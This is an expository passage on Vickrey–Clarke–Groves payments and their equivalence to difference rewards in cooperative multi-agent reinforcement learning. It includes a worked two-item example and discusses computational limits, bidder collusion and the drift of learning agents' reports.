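The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payment, or VCG payment, charges each agent for what its presence takes from everyone else. It extends the second-price rule to several different items. Let $W$ be the greatest total value the market can produce, $W_{-i}$ the greatest total without agent $i$, and $v_i$ the value of what agent $i$ receives. The payment and the profit it leaves are

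$$t_i = W_{-i} - (W - v_i), \qquad v_i - t_i = W - W_{-i}.$$

An agent's profit is its marginal contribution, the amount by which the total would fall without it. The agent can therefore do no better than report its values truthfully, because doing so helps produce the greatest total.

Garrido-Merchán works through an example with two items, A and B. The first bidder values A at 6 and the second values B at 5. The third values the pair at 9 and either item alone at nothing. The best allocation gives A to the first bidder and B to the second, for a total value of 11.

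| Bidder | Value received | Others' best total without it | Others' total with it | Payment | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 9 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Second | 5 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Third | 0 | 11 | 11 | 0 | 0 |

Without the first bidder, the total would be 9 instead of 11, so its contribution is 2, which is also its profit.

Cooperative reinforcement learning uses the same quantity under the name "difference reward". An agent's difference reward is the team's result minus the result the team would have had if that agent had taken some default action. Garrido-Merchán shows that when the default is to be absent, the difference reward is the profit the agent has left after its VCG payment. Designers of learning teams use difference rewards because they reflect each agent's own effect more clearly than a fully shared reward does.

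Garrido-Merchán calls the payment of 4 a measure of harm rather than a market price, but here it also measures scarcity. With a second copy of A, the first bidder could keep one and the third could have the other together with B. The total would be 15, which is 4 more than with one copy, so another A is worth 4. By the same calculation, another B is worth 3, which is the second bidder's payment.

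When an agent wins several units, the price per unit may not match the value of one more unit. Suppose two identical units are on sale, and one buyer values its first unit at 8 and its second at 6, while a rival values one unit at 4. The first buyer wins both and pays 4 in total, or 2 per unit, although a third unit would be worth 4 to the rival.

A difference reward also has any fault present in the team result it is based on. In the permit simulation, the refineries' joint profit rose when the losing bid fell. Subtracting a term that the loser can't influence doesn't change that, so the loser would still do best to bid zero. Garrido-Merchán proves in general that replacing a shared reward with difference rewards leaves the pure equilibria unchanged. To avoid zero prices, the designer would have to include the permits' value to the refineries in the team result and leave payments out.

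To compute VCG payments, the auctioneer has to know what each agent would gain from every combination of items it might win, and 20 different items make more than a million combinations. The auctioneer also has to solve the allocation problem again for each winner, with that winner left out. In a simulation, a designer can instead rerun events with one agent removed, but in a live market nobody observes what would have happened without that agent.

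If the auctioneer has to learn how the environment works, the guarantees weaken. *Online Learning for Dynamic Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanism in Unknown Environments* (2025) proposes a method that charges nothing during some learning periods and ensures only approximately that bidders don't lose by taking part. Its analysis of truthful bidding also assumes that other bidders' strategies are stationary, which isn't true when all the agents are learning at once.

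Bidders can also easily manipulate the payments together. In Garrido-Merchán's example, suppose the first and second bidders both report a value of 9. The best total for the other bidders is 9 whether or not the first takes part, so the first pays nothing, and the same holds for the second. Each exaggeration removes the other bidder's payment and leaves the bidder's own unchanged. The two would still win for free if their items were really worth only 3 and 2 to them, even though the third bidder values the two items together at 9.

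Agents could pay each other for this kind of favour. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* finds that users gain from letting their agents pay one another in both first-price and second-price auctions, though the seller in a first-price auction with two bidders still gets some revenue.

VCG bidders might lower their payments without an agreement. The first bidder wins A and pays 4 whether it reports 6 or 9, so its reward gives it no reason to keep reporting 6. The reports of two learning agents could therefore drift upwards, just as a losing bidder's report in a second-price auction can drift below its true value. The payment for A would then fall to zero, even though another A would still be worth 4.
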